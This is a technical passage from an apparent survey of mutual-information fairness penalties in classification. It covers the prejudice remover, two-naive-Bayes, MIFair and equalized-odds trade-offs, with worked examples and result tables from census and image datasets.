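Suppose everyone in one group has a score of 0.4. In a second group of the same size, half the people score 0.7 and half score 0.1. Both groups average 0.4. The penalty depends on the scores only through these averages, so it is zero. If loans go to people who score above 0.5, nobody in the first group gets one and half of the second group does. The mutual information between decision and group is 0.216 nats, or 0.35 on the normalized scale, about three times the value for naive Bayes on the Adult dataset in 2012.

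A larger η would not help, because the penalty's slope is also zero for everyone when the averages match.

The penalty can also be positive when the decisions are equal. If everyone in one group scores 0.9 and everyone in the other scores 0.6, they all get loans and the gap in approval rates is zero. But the penalty is 0.063 nats per person, so training gives up some accuracy to reduce a difference in scores that affects no decision.

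### Model-based and actual independence

Equal average scores would give each group the same expected loan rate if the bank made each decision at random, with the applicant's score as the probability of a loan. In the example with scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.1, about 40% of each group would get loans. Kamishima and colleagues call this model-based independence, meaning that an outcome drawn at random from the model's probabilities is independent of S. Actual independence means that the decisions people get after the threshold is applied are independent of S, which for yes-or-no decisions is demographic parity.

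They give two reasons why a model can have model-based independence without actual independence. One is the deterministic decision rule, which turns a score of 0.51 into a certain yes and 0.49 into a certain no. The other is model bias, the difference between the data's true distribution and the distribution the model uses to approximate it.

Model bias matters for naive Bayes because the model includes its own estimate of how features are distributed in each group. Checking for independence inside the model means averaging the scores over that estimated distribution, which may differ from the real one. Suppose half of each group would repay a loan, and the bank records one yes-or-no feature. In group A, 50% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would default have the feature. In group B, the figures are 90% and 50%. A naive Bayes model fitted to each group has an average score of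 0.5 in both.

Now suppose the bank's table contains the same column twice. Naive Bayes treats the copies as independent, so its modelled population includes people who have the feature in one column but not the other, though no such person exists. The average score in this modelled population is still 0.5 for both groups, so model-based independence holds exactly. Among real people, the average is 0.45 in group A and 0.55 in group B, so even a lottery that used each person's score as their chance of success would favour group B by nine percentage points.

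Kamishima and colleagues isolate the effect of the decision rule with another small model, in which the true outcome is independent of S by construction and the only other feature is binary. They vary the share of favourable outcomes and apply the usual threshold. Their probabilities imply that when the share is 40%, 32% of group 0 and nobody in group 1 get favourable decisions. When the share is 60%, 38% of group 0 and all of group 1 do. The favoured group changes even though both groups always have the same average score. They report that decisions are independent of S at only three values of the share, but their probabilities give equality at 50% and throughout two ranges, below 29% and above 62%, where everyone gets the same decision.

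Logistic regression avoids model bias because it does not describe how features are distributed. It only scores a person whose features are known, so the only way to find a group's average score is to average over people in the data, who come from the true distribution. The 2012 penalty already did this. (A sample can still differ by chance from future applicants.) The decision rule is therefore the only remaining cause of unequal decisions for the prejudice remover.

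### How two-naive-Bayes closes the gap

The two-naive-Bayes loop avoids both problems because it classifies the training data and counts the decisions. The counts of men and women with high and low incomes set the starting odds for each group's model. The loop changes these four counts as if the data had contained a different mix of people, and leaves the factors for the other features unchanged.

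For every 1,000 people, the Adult dataset has roughly 200 men with high incomes, 467 men with low incomes, 37 women with high incomes and 297 women with low incomes. To raise women's starting odds, the loop moves 4.7 women (1% of the number of low-income men) from the low-income count to the high-income count, which raises the odds from 0.125 to 0.143. To lower men's starting odds, it moves 0.37 men (1% of the number of high-income women) from the high-income count to the low-income count, which lowers the odds from 0.428 to 0.427. Kamishima and colleagues added a check that stops the loop before any count becomes negative.

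The two kinds of step differ greatly in size because each depends on a count from the opposite group. In *Fairness-aware Naive Bayes Classifier for Data with Multiple Sensitive Features*, Boulitsakis-Logothetis (2022) instead made each step proportional to the group's own count, and reported that performance improved greatly, especially when the groups differed a lot in size.

The loop stops when the gap closes, whether or not the number of favourable decisions matches the data. In the 2018 experiment on Adult, the two nearly matched, with 23.4% of decisions and 23.5% of labels favourable.

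### A penalty computed from decisions

Kamishima and colleagues then changed their penalty to target actual independence. The formula for mutual information stays the same, but each person contributes a decision of 0 or 1 instead of a score, so the share of a group at or above the threshold replaces the group's average score. In the example with scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.1, the penalty rises from zero to 0.216 nats per person.

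Like the parity gap of decisions, the modified penalty has no useful slope for gradient methods. Kamishima and colleagues therefore used Powell's method, which needs only the value of the objective. The method searches the space of weights along one direction at a time, keeps the best point it finds, and uses the progress so far to choose new directions.

Each trial point requires recomputing the decision for everyone in the data, and the search has many directions to try because each group has its own weight for every category of every feature. Kamishima and colleagues wrote that the method had to run faster and suggested smooth approximations, which researchers working on surrogates later studied in detail.

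### Results on two censuses

They tested both penalties on a version of Adult with 15,696 records and on a Dutch census with 60,420. In the Dutch data, the favourable outcome is a high-income occupation and S is again sex. The plain logistic regression did not use sex. They set η to 30 for the original penalty, just before accuracy began to fall, and to 10,000 for the modified one, where the results had levelled off. The figures come from five-fold cross-validation. Recall is the share of people with favourable labels who get favourable decisions.

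| Data and method | Accuracy | Normalized index | Parity gap | Favourable decisions | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.045 | 0.172 | 18.5% | 0.599 |
| Adult, original penalty | 0.814 | 0.026 | 0.056 | 5.0% | 0.211 |
| Adult, modified penalty | 0.828 | 0.00007 | 0.008 | 24.1% | 0.646 |
| Dutch, logistic regression | 0.819 | 0.022 | 0.171 | 42.2% | 0.753 |
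| Dutch, original penalty | 0.790 | 0.023 | 0.161 | 32.0% | 0.616 |
| Dutch, modified penalty | 0.716 | 0.0000005 | 0.001 | 63.5% | 0.869 |

On Adult, the modified penalty removed 95% of the gap and gave higher accuracy than the original penalty. On the Dutch data, the original penalty lowered accuracy by three points, narrowed the gap by only one point and left the normalized index slightly higher than before. The modified penalty closed the Dutch gap, but accuracy fell by ten points and the model gave favourable decisions to 63.5% of people, although only 47.6% had favourable labels.

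Scores and decisions can also diverge on much larger data sets. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) trained neural networks on 1.1 million US census records to predict who has public health coverage. It measured unfairness as the largest relative difference between any group's rate and the overall rate. For groups that combined several attributes, such as sex and race, a prejudice remover kept every group's average score within 50% of the overall average, with little loss in the networks' ability to rank people. When the paper measured decisions instead of scores, no penalty weight it tested kept the largest difference within even 100%.

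### How the original penalty narrowed the gap on Adult

The 2012 paper did not report how many people received favourable decisions, but its other figures suggested that very few did. The 2018 paper confirms this. With the original penalty, only 5% of people received a favourable decision, although 23.5% had high incomes. The model found about one in five of the high earners. Its predictions of high income were nearly always correct, with a precision of 0.986, so it had kept only the most obvious cases.

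If men make up two thirds of these records, as they do in the full data set, a gap of 0.056 means that about 7% of men and 1% of women got favourable decisions. These rates reproduce the reported normalized index almost exactly. Men were therefore about five times as likely as women to get a favourable decision. With the modified penalty, the gap was much smaller and the model found three times as many high earners, so the improvement did not come from refusing more people.

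With η above 100, models trained with the original penalty put everyone in the same class. Doing so always minimises a demographic parity penalty, as *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers* (2023) also points out. In the experiments in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017), models went from being accurate but unfair to predicting the same value for everyone as the penalty weight grew.

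But a constant model does not minimise the prejudice remover's objective, even when η is very large. The penalty is zero whenever the groups' average scores match, and training can make them match by shifting each group's constant term. The other weights can still separate likely high earners from everyone else, so such a model has the same penalty as a constant one and a lower prediction loss. The collapse therefore probably happened because the optimiser failed to find a better solution. This fits the inventors' observation that their penalty is not convex and is hard to optimise when η is large. The modified penalty stayed relatively stable at much higher values of η.

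### Separate thresholds for each group

Kamishima and colleagues made the same comparison with a form of post-processing that Faisal Kamiran and colleagues had proposed in 2012. In the original version, members of the advantaged group need a score of at least τ, which is between 0.5 and 1, and members of the disadvantaged group need only 1 − τ. With τ = 0.6, the disadvantaged group's threshold is 0.4, which is equivalent to treating a wrong refusal in that group as 1.5 times as bad as a wrong approval.

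Kamishima and colleagues let the two thresholds vary separately. Their model-based version trains one naive Bayes model per group and then gives both models the same starting odds, taken from the whole population, which is equivalent to moving the thresholds. If 30% of men, 11% of women and 23.7% of the whole population have high incomes, men would need a score of 0.58 from their original model to be classified as high-income, and women would need 0.28 from theirs.

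The version for actual independence searches over every possible rate of favourable decisions. For each rate, it adjusts the starting odds until both groups reach that rate in the data, and it keeps the rate whose model fits the labels best. Sorting people by score first makes this fast. Kamishima and colleagues extended the method to other classifiers by adding a constant to each group's scores instead. They applied this to logistic regression and to a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between the classes and need not produce probabilities. Model-based independence is not defined for a classifier without probabilities.

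| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult gap | Dutch accuracy | Dutch gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes without sex | 0.820 | 0.348 | 0.787 | 0.159 |
| Naive Bayes, same starting odds | 0.820 | 0.160 | 0.808 | 0.346 |
| Naive Bayes, fitted to decisions | 0.837 | 0.002 | 0.765 | −0.002 |
| Two-naive-Bayes | 0.825 | 0.000 | 0.757 | −0.003 |
| Logistic regression, fitted to decisions | 0.840 | 0.000 | 0.778 | −0.001 |
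| Support vector machine, fitted to decisions | 0.839 | 0.000 | 0.777 | −0.001 |

The Dutch results for naive Bayes are the paper's clearest evidence that model-based independence can fail in practice. The model with the same starting odds satisfies model-based independence exactly, yet its gap is more than twice that of ordinary naive Bayes. Part of the increase may come from using sex, which the ordinary model did not have. Fitting the same kind of model to decisions brought the gap to almost zero.

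The table also shows a weakness of the modified penalty. At practically the same gap, logistic regression with adjusted constants was 1.2 points more accurate on Adult and 6.2 points more accurate on the Dutch data. The prejudice remover could have produced the same model, since it also has separate weights and a separate constant for each group. The L2 term and the finite η change its objective slightly, but are unlikely to explain six points. Powell's method probably failed to reach a much better solution that a simple search over constants found. Larger studies have since compared penalties with group thresholds more thoroughly.

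The threshold methods gained some of their accuracy by accepting fewer people, giving favourable decisions to only 16% or 17% on Adult. A university with a fixed number of places could not accept fewer people, so Kamishima and colleagues also tested versions that kept the share of favourable decisions at its level in the training data. On Adult, accuracy fell to 0.825 for naive Bayes, the same as for two-naive-Bayes, and to 0.833 for logistic regression. On the Dutch data, it fell by less than one percentage point.

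### Accuracy on fair labels

All these accuracies measure agreement with the recorded labels. If the labels reflect discrimination, a model that corrects for it will seem less accurate. Real data rarely include fair labels for comparison, so Kamishima and colleagues generated data with known fair labels.

Each artificial person has 20 random yes-or-no features. Eighteen determine the fair label and the other two determine S, both with a little random noise, so the fair label is independent of S. The unfair label depends on all 20 features, so it carries information about S. Half of the labels of each kind are favourable. The researchers generated 100 pairs of data sets with 10,000 people in each, trained every method on the unfair labels in one set, and tested it on both kinds of label in the other.

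| Method | Accuracy on fair labels | Accuracy on unfair labels | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.894 | 0.984 | 0.189 |
| Original penalty | 0.920 | 0.928 | 0.033 |
| Modified penalty | 0.906 | 0.924 | 0.020 |
| Logistic regression, fitted to decisions | 0.922 | 0.933 | 0.012 |
| Two-naive-Bayes | 0.932 | 0.908 | 0.014 |

The original penalty raised accuracy on the fair labels from 0.894 to 0.920 but lowered accuracy on the unfair labels by more than five percentage points. An ordinary evaluation would have shown only the fall, because it uses only the unfair labels. Logistic regression matched nearly all the unfair labels and 89% of the fair ones, so the two kinds of label agree for roughly 90% of people. A model that predicted every fair label correctly would therefore score only about 90% on the unfair labels, eight points below logistic regression.

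The modified penalty had a smaller gap than the original but was less accurate on the fair labels, perhaps again because of the weaker search. The original penalty did much better here than on Adult, probably because half the labels here are favourable. Scores then centre near the threshold, so groups with equal average scores are more likely to have equal shares above it.

The design favours demographic parity because the fair labels satisfy it by construction. If the fair labels had different rates in the two groups, a method that enforced equal rates would get some of them wrong.

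Few real data sets have two sets of labels. Defrance and colleagues used one with records of 856 school students. It includes people's predictions of how each student would do, based on those records, and the actual results, which are probably less biased. The researchers trained models on the human predictions with several fairness methods. Fairer models were less accurate when tested on the human predictions but more accurate when tested on the actual results, where the methods that had looked best on the human predictions did worse. The data set is small, but the pattern matches the artificial test.

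A fairness rule can sometimes undo bias in the data. Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl studied data in which some records of a disadvantaged group are missing and some of its favourable labels have been changed to unfavourable. They proved that the most accurate classifier satisfying equal opportunity on the biased data can be the same as the most accurate classifier on the original data. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, found the exact conditions for this result, assuming that both groups originally have the same rate of favourable outcomes and that the best classifier accepts the same share of each.

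Let r be the disadvantaged group's share of the population and δ, which is below one half, the chance that a person's original label differs from what the best classifier predicts. Favourable records of the group survive with probability β₁ and unfavourable ones with probability β₀, and a surviving favourable label changes to unfavourable with probability ν. One of the two conditions is

(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r[(1 − δ)β₁(1 − 2ν) − δβ₀] > 0

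One condition concerns the people whom the best classifier would accept. The term with 1 − r is the net number of correct labels gained by accepting such people in the advantaged group, and the term with r is the same quantity in the biased records of the disadvantaged group. The second term can be negative, in which case a classifier trained on those records without a fairness constraint would reject them. Equal opportunity links the decisions for the two groups, so the advantaged group's more reliable records can outweigh the biased ones. The other condition does the same for people whom the best classifier would reject.

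If two thirds of the population are in the advantaged group and δ is 0.1, that group contributes 0.53 to the sum. Suppose the disadvantaged group is missing half of its favourable records and none of its unfavourable ones, and 60% of the remaining favourable labels have changed. That group then contributes −0.06, so the total is still positive, at 0.47. The other condition also holds, so equal opportunity recovers the best classifier from these data.

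Equal opportunity suits this kind of damage because the surviving favourable labels are a random sample of the group's original ones, so a classifier's acceptance rate among them is the same as before. Demographic parity, the prejudice remover's target, is less dependable here. Blum and Stangl constructed a case in which it can't recover the best classifier, and Sharma and Deshpande derived separate conditions under which it can.

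## Penalties for other criteria and for many groups, 2018 to 2026

The 2012 prejudice remover targeted only demographic parity. Researchers who wanted a different criterion kept the form of the penalty and changed the variables inside the mutual information. This raised the questions of which criterion to choose and how much enforcing each one reduces accuracy.

### One template, several criteria

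In MIFair, by Monnier and colleagues, the developer only has to choose the quantity that should not depend on the group, and the penalty is the mutual information between that quantity and S. The loan example from the start shows how much this choice matters. Of 100 men, 60 would repay, and of 100 women, 40 would. The bank approves 75% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default, regardless of sex.

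| Criterion | Penalty | Value in the loan example (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | I(Ŷ;S) | 0.0061 |
| Equalized odds | I(Ŷ;S), within each value of Y | 0 |
| Equal opportunity | I(Ŷ;S), only where Y=1 | 0 |
| Equal accuracy | I(1{Ŷ=Y};S) | 0.00007 |

The variable 1{Ŷ=Y} is 1 when the decision is correct and 0 when it is wrong. The bank decides correctly for 77 of the men and 78 of the women, so this penalty is almost zero. Training with the first penalty would change the bank's decisions, but training with the second would not.

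For equalized odds, the conditional mutual information I(Ŷ;S|Y) weights each true outcome by how common it is. In the Adult dataset, that gives low earners three quarters of the weight. MIFair lets the developer set the two weights separately.

Ghassami, Khodadadian and Kiyavash (2018), in *Fairness in Supervised Learning*, used conditional mutual information for equalized odds before MIFair did. They did not add a penalty to a classifier's loss. Their method first replaces the features X with a compressed variable U and then predicts Y from U alone. They choose U to minimise

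α I(X;U) + β I(U;S|Y) − I(U;Y)

The first term limits how much detail U keeps about each person, which guards against overfitting. The second penalises violations of equalized odds, and the third rewards information about the outcome. Ghassami and colleagues proved that their algorithm converges when β is small enough, and left tests on real data for future work. The algorithm did not always converge for larger β. They suggested that some levels of fairness may therefore be impossible to reach at a given accuracy, which may be true, but failure to converge is weak evidence for it.

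Monnier and colleagues credit Cho, Hwang and Suh with extending the prejudice remover to equalized odds in 2020, using an adversarial estimate of the mutual information. Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025) continue the work on compressed variables in *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint*, which covers the case where the designer sees neither S nor the task variable directly. They allow a small dependence on S, so they can approximate mutual information with a quadratic function and, under certain constraints, solve the problem in closed form.

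### The dispute over demographic parity

A practical advantage of demographic parity is that people can check it without knowing the true outcomes. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks adopted it. They urge people to compare the groups' rates of favourable outcomes before relying on demographic parity.

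Their hypothetical bank has 8,000 mortgage applicants: 6,000 who are well established in the workforce, of whom 2,000 repay on time, and 2,000 younger ones, of whom 200 do. In one case, the bank preselects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, in both groups. This satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, but selecting 30% of applicants at random would do equally well. The bank is right about 59% of applicants, and would be right about 72.5% if it refused everybody.

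Even if the bank could foresee every outcome, demographic parity would force it to make at least 467 mistakes. It would make the fewest by lending to 467 younger people who would default. Whether that is a fault depends on why the younger group repays less often and whether the repayment records are accurate.

Defenders of demographic parity start from the second doubt. *How to be fair?* (2024) describes parity as an assumption that the label is independent of S in a fair world that nobody can observe. A biasing process distorts that world into the data we have. On this view, a model that reproduces the recorded labels also reproduces the distortion.

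Equalized odds can go wrong when the recorded labels are biased. Suppose 40% of men and 40% of women are qualified for a job, but past managers recorded half of the qualified women as unqualified. A model that copies the records accepts 40% of the men and 20% of the women. Its conditional mutual information is zero, because it treats everyone with the same recorded label alike. A second model accepts everyone who is really qualified. Among people recorded as unqualified, it accepts a quarter of the women and none of the men, so its conditional mutual information is 0.062 nats. A penalty for equalized odds would therefore push the second model towards the first.

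Equal opportunity does not have this fault in the example, because both models accept everyone recorded as qualified and so have a penalty of zero. This fits Sharma and Deshpande's finding that equal opportunity can sometimes recover the best classifier from labels damaged in this way.

So the disagreement is largely about what Y measures. Y may record an event, such as the repayment of a loan, which a bank observes only for people it lent to. It may also record a decision, such as a manager's judgement of a candidate, and the manager may be prejudiced. The developer cannot tell from the data set alone which labels to trust. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) points out that a decision-maker can also enforce parity only in part and trade it against other goals. A penalty with a moderate η enforces parity in this partial way.

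### Features that may justify a difference

Some critics of demographic parity ask which features may legitimately produce a difference between groups, instead of judging fairness by the whole gap or by the recorded labels. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) gives the example that working hours can justify different salaries even if they differ between men and women, but being a husband or a wife cannot.

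The survey splits the parity gap accordingly. The explained part is

Σ [P(e | men) − P(e | women)] × P*(e)

where e runs over the values of the legitimate feature and P*(e) is the average of the two groups' rates of favourable decisions at that value. Suppose 80% of men and 50% of women work full time. Among full-time workers, 40% of men and 30% of women get a high salary, and among part-time workers 10% of each do. The overall rates are 34% and 20%, a gap of 14 points. The explained part is 0.3 × 0.35 − 0.3 × 0.10, or 7.5 points. The other 6.5 points come from the unequal treatment of full-time workers.

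In *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into penalties. They call the legitimate features critical, denote them C, and write the remaining dependence as I(Ŷ;S|C). Their examples include a coding test for software engineers and the ability to lift weights for firefighters. Similarly, in US law, the Equal Pay Act allows pay differences explained by merit or seniority, and employment law has a business necessity defence. That defence failed in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, where the Supreme Court found that certain aptitude tests were unrelated to the job.

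In their case study, a penalty for demographic parity greatly reduced the weight of the critical feature, because that feature was correlated with S. This reduction is a way to measure the problem critics complain about, that a model can reach parity by giving less weight to whether people can do the job.

Conditioning on C can also expose bias that I(Ŷ;S) misses. Dutta and colleagues imagine an advertisement for a software job that appears only to men with strong coding skills and women with weak ones. If half of the men and half of the women have strong skills, half of each group sees the advertisement, so I(Ŷ;S) is zero. Within each skill level, however, sex alone determines who sees it, so I(Ŷ;S|C) reaches its maximum, ln 2.

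The penalty can also penalize a fair model. Suppose a test score is the sum of a person's ability and an advantage that one group has, and a model subtracts the advantage before deciding. The decision then depends only on ability. But among people with the same score, those without the advantage must have more ability, so the decision and group are statistically dependent given the score, and the correction increases the penalty.

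Dutta and colleagues list six properties that a measure of unjustified disparity should have, and prove that no measure computed from the distribution of the data alone can have all six. Conditional mutual information fully satisfies two. A refinement that counts only the information about S that is in the decision but not in C satisfies four, but it does not detect the biased advertisement. A measure with all six needs a causal model of how S affects the features, which developers rarely have.

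Somebody must also decide which features are legitimate. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) analyses a tribunal case about a credit-scoring model that used four protected characteristics. The law ruled out gender. Age was not legitimate in that case, but the tribunal accepted that it might be when a lender assesses young people with little credit history. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends leaving such decisions to domain experts or legal officers.

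*Fair Enough?* (2023) warns against counting every feature that correlates with job performance as job-related, because hardly anything would then qualify as indirect discrimination. The red-lining effect would become lawful by definition, since if postcodes predicted repayment, a lender could justify any difference that using them produced.

### What equalized odds costs

Of these criteria, equalized odds now has the most developed theory of its cost in lost predictive power. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, places every model on a plane with two coordinates:

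v = I(Ŷ;S|Y) and u = I(Ŷ;Y)

The violation v is zero exactly when equalized odds holds. The utility u is the information the decision provides about the true outcome. The bank in the loan example has v = 0 and u = 0.16 nats, out of a possible 0.69. The frontier is the highest attainable utility at each level of violation.

Xu proves that a mixture of two models can reach any point on the frontier or come arbitrarily close to it. Suppose a coin toss independent of everything else picks model A with probability w and model B otherwise, and the output includes the result of the toss. The toss carries no information about Y, so by the chain rule the mixture's utility is w u_A + (1 − w) u_B. The violation averages in the same way. If A has v = 0.02 and u = 0.20, and B has v = 0 and u = 0.10, an even mixture has v = 0.01 and u = 0.15. A single model with v = 0.01 and u = 0.12 is therefore not the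 best available.

Mixtures of two models can achieve any combination of utility and violation on the straight line between them, so the frontier never falls below that line. Each further equal reduction in violation therefore lowers utility by at least as much as the one before.

The result depends on revealing which model the coin chose for each decision. If that choice is hidden, an even mixture of a model that favours men and one that favours women by the same amount can show no dependence on sex. Xu's definition averages the two models' violations, which seems right because a biased model made every decision.

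A second theorem says what a small violation guarantees. Take any bounded function h of the decision and any bounded function g of the group, and subtract from each its average within each true outcome. Then

average over Y of |covariance of h and g given Y| ≤ √(2 I(Ŷ;S|Y)) × max|h| × max|g|

The proof writes the covariance as a sum over the difference between the actual joint distribution and the one that independence would give. Pinsker's inequality bounds the size of this difference by a square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and averaging over Y gives the result. (Xu states the theorem for functions whose average is zero within every outcome at once. For a yes-or-no decision that says anything about Y, only the zero function qualifies, but the proof still works if one subtracts the averages separately.)

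Suppose the two groups are equally large and half of the people with each true outcome get a favourable decision. If group and decision are both coded as +1 and −1, their covariance equals the gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions. A violation of 0.001 nats then allows an average gap of up to √0.002, or about 4.5 percentage points. The quadratic approximation from the first section gives the same figure, so the bound is about as tight as it can be in this balanced case.

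A third theorem shows that the trade-off is unavoidable under two conditions. The other features X must be independent of S among people with the same outcome, and each outcome must occur in every group. The highest utility compatible with equalized odds is then that of the best model that ignores S.

This is because a model that uses S and has v = 0 could apply its rule for men to everybody. Among people with the same outcome, men and women have the same distribution of X, so the rule would give both groups the same distribution of decisions. Since v = 0, the women's original decisions already had that distribution. The joint distribution of decision and outcome would therefore stay the same, so the model gains nothing from using S.

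Knowing S can still improve predictions when repayment rates differ, because the bank can use the right starting odds for each group. Under the theorem's conditions, a model cannot use that knowledge to predict better while keeping error rates equal. But the first condition is hard to meet. It fails for the full set of features in Adult, because the values "husband" and "wife" reveal sex among both high and low earners. Xu acknowledges that raw data may not meet the condition, and that the general question of when the trade-off is unavoidable remains open.

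### Xu's experiments

Xu then trained neural networks with an estimate of I(Ŷ;S|Y) as the penalty, computed from the average scores in each combination of outcome and group. The penalty has weight λ, which ranges from 0 to 1, and the prediction loss has weight 1 − λ. Besides Adult, the datasets include COMPAS (criminal records, with reoffending as the outcome and race as S), a bank's marketing records, and CelebA (about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with smiling as the outcome and sex as S).

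Xu evaluated each network both by drawing decisions at random with the score as the probability, as in Kamishima and colleagues' model-based independence, and by applying a threshold. The gap below is the average of the groups' differences in the two error rates. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with a favourable outcome has a higher score than one without, so 0.5 is no better than random ranking. Each figure is the best that any tested λ reached within the limit.

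| Data and type of decision | Limit on gap | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, lottery | 0.01 | 0.680 | 0.793 |
| Bank, lottery | 0.01 | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| Bank, lottery | 0.02 | 0.865 | 0.914 |
| COMPAS, lottery | 0.01 | 0.546 | 0.697 |
| CelebA, lottery | 0.01 | 0.545 | 0.894 |
| Adult, threshold | 0.05 | 0.791 | 0.803 |
| Adult, threshold | 0.02 | 0.751 | 0.494 |
| COMPAS, threshold | 0.05 | 0.502 | 0.525 |
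| CelebA, threshold | 0.05 | 0.835 | 0.915 |
| CelebA, threshold | 0.02 | 0.482 | 0.500 |

On the bank data, the loss of accuracy grew as the limit tightened, as the theory predicts. Lowering the limit from 0.02 to 0.01 reduced accuracy by more than three points.

With thresholds, the strictest results are useless as predictions. On Adult at a limit of 0.02, the network ranked people no better than chance and was less accurate than always predicting a low income. The same happened on COMPAS and CelebA. All three results come from λ = 1, which gives the prediction loss no weight, so the network was not trained to predict the outcome.

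The lottery results look much better, partly because a network can shrink the gap between groups without changing how it ranks people. If every score moves halfway towards 0.5, the differences between the groups' average scores halve and the violation falls to about a quarter, but the order of the scores and every decision made with a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. The CelebA results fit this pattern. At a limit of 0.01, the scores still ranked people very well, but the lottery was right only 54.5% of the time, which suggests that most scores were close to 0.5.

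On Adult, the penalty achieved little more than leaving sex out of the inputs. An ordinary network trained without that feature had a lottery gap of 0.012, an accuracy of 0.713 and an AUROC of 0.793. The penalised network that met the 0.02 limit had a gap of 0.015, an accuracy of 0.696 and an AUROC of 0.794. The two were also practically equal with thresholds. Leaving out sex had done very little for demographic parity in earlier experiments, but equalized odds, unlike demographic parity, permits the differences that follow from unequal incomes.

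Xu also ran a test with 20 occupations and nine racial groups, using a census sample of 2,576 people. With a violation of at most 0.005 nats, the lottery picked the right occupation 8.7% of the time, compared with 5% for a uniform guess. This shows that the penalty can handle many outcomes and groups at once, though no method predicted occupation well in this test.

### Eight groups at once

A model can approve men and women at equal rates, and White and Black people at equal rates, and still discriminate by combination of sex and race. If the four combinations are equally common and the model approves every White woman and every Black man but nobody else, each sex and each race has an approval rate of 50%. The decision then has zero mutual information with either attribute alone, but its mutual information with the pair is ln 2. Zero mutual information with the pair guarantees zero with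 each attribute, which is why MIFair treats all the sensitive attributes together as one variable.

Monnier and colleagues tested the penalty on Adult with eight groups, defined by race (White or not), sex, and whether the person lives in a family. The largest group made up 48% of the people and the smallest 2%. They trained a small neural network on about 34,000 records in a single batch, so that every group was present at each step. As η rose, the targeted mutual information fell sharply and most gaps between pairs of groups narrowed, including the widest initial gaps, which were between groups that differed in all three attributes.

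They report the η at which every pairwise gap drops to 0.2 or less, a range they say people often consider acceptable. This η was about 0.16 for demographic parity and about 13 for equal opportunity, roughly 80 times as large. For equal accuracy, the network met the limit without any penalty.

A limit of 0.2 is very loose. In Adult, the share of people recorded as having a high income differs by 0.19 between men and women, so the data that prompted this work would meet the limit. A model that approved 22% of one group and 2% of another would also meet it.

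The measure itself also penalizes gaps less when they affect small groups, because it weights each group by its size. If the overall approval rate is 50% and a group with 2% of the people has a rate of 34%, the mutual information is about 0.001 nats, the same as for a gap of 4.5 percentage points between two groups of equal size. Training will therefore tend to close gaps between large groups first.

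Results were weaker under equal opportunity, where small groups had a further problem. The penalty counts only people with high incomes, who make up a quarter of the Adult dataset. A group with 2% of the training records has about 680 people. At the average rate, perhaps 170 of them would have high incomes, and a poorer group would have fewer. Monnier and colleagues found the least improvement for groups of people who were not White, and attribute this to unreliable estimates.

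As η rose, ordinary accuracy fell faster than accuracy averaged equally over the eight groups. Monnier and colleagues interpret this as a partial correction for the under-representation of small groups. A less favorable explanation is that the penalty may make the model predict fewer high incomes, which would reduce accuracy only slightly in groups where few people have high incomes.

They also report starting values of 0.0037 nats for demographic parity, 0.0029 for equal opportunity and 0.0019 for equal accuracy, and conclude that the unpenalised network was least biased in its accuracy. But they say elsewhere that these raw values are not generally comparable across criteria. The demographic parity figure is also hard to reconcile with the 0.0283 nats they report for an unpenalised network on Adult in another experiment, which used only sex and a finer division by race.

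In the CelebA experiment, a network classified hair as blond, brown or black, and S combined sex with whether the person was labelled "chubby". The strongest penalty cut the mutual information by 96% and reduced accuracy by at most 9.1%. Under the quadratic approximation, about a fifth of the original differences probably remained.

### When equal accuracy makes opportunity less equal

Monnier and colleagues also measured how a penalty affected the criteria it did not target. When they trained on the Adult dataset for equal accuracy, the accuracy gaps closed, but the gaps in favourable decisions narrowed only slightly and the gaps in equal opportunity grew substantially.

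The rates of high income suggest how this can happen. Suppose a model correctly identifies 60% of high earners of each sex, and wrongly classifies 8% of low-earning men and 3% of low-earning women as high earners. Since 30% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, the model classifies 82% of men and 93% of women correctly. It could narrow this gap by misclassifying more high-earning women. If it misclassified all of them and its other predictions stayed the same, its accuracy for women would fall to 86%. The accuracy gap would shrink from 11 points to four, but the gap in equal opportunity would grow from zero to 60 points.

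Equal accuracy is an especially risky target in data like these, because the disadvantaged group is the one the model usually classifies correctly. It does so by predicting a low income for nearly everyone in that group.

### A comparison with a broken baseline

Monnier and colleagues also compared MIFair with another penalty for demographic parity, published by Cho, Hwang and Suh in 2020. That penalty uses kernel density estimation to approximate the share of each group above the threshold. They tested both on Adult, with 20 groups defined by sex and race. In the table, total deviation is the distance between each group's rate of favourable decisions and the overall rate, summed over all groups. The first column gives η as a fraction of its maximum.

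| η | Accuracy, MIFair | Accuracy, kernel | Total deviation, MIFair | Total deviation, kernel | Mutual information, MIFair | Mutual information, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.846 | 0.846 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.0283 | 0.0283 |
| 0.5 | 0.834 | 0.760 | 0.610 | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 0.827 | 0.676 | 0.541 | 0.086 | 0.012 | 0.035 |
| 0.9 | 0.788 | 0.602 | 0.191 | 0.081 | 0.0045 | 0.0054 |

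Monnier and colleagues conclude that MIFair is substantially more accurate than the kernel penalty while still approaching an unbiased model. Refusing everyone would give an accuracy of about 0.75 on these records, with a total deviation and mutual information of zero. The kernel penalty does worse on all three measures, with accuracies of 0.676 and 0.602. It probably failed to train properly, so outperforming it is only weak evidence for MIFair.

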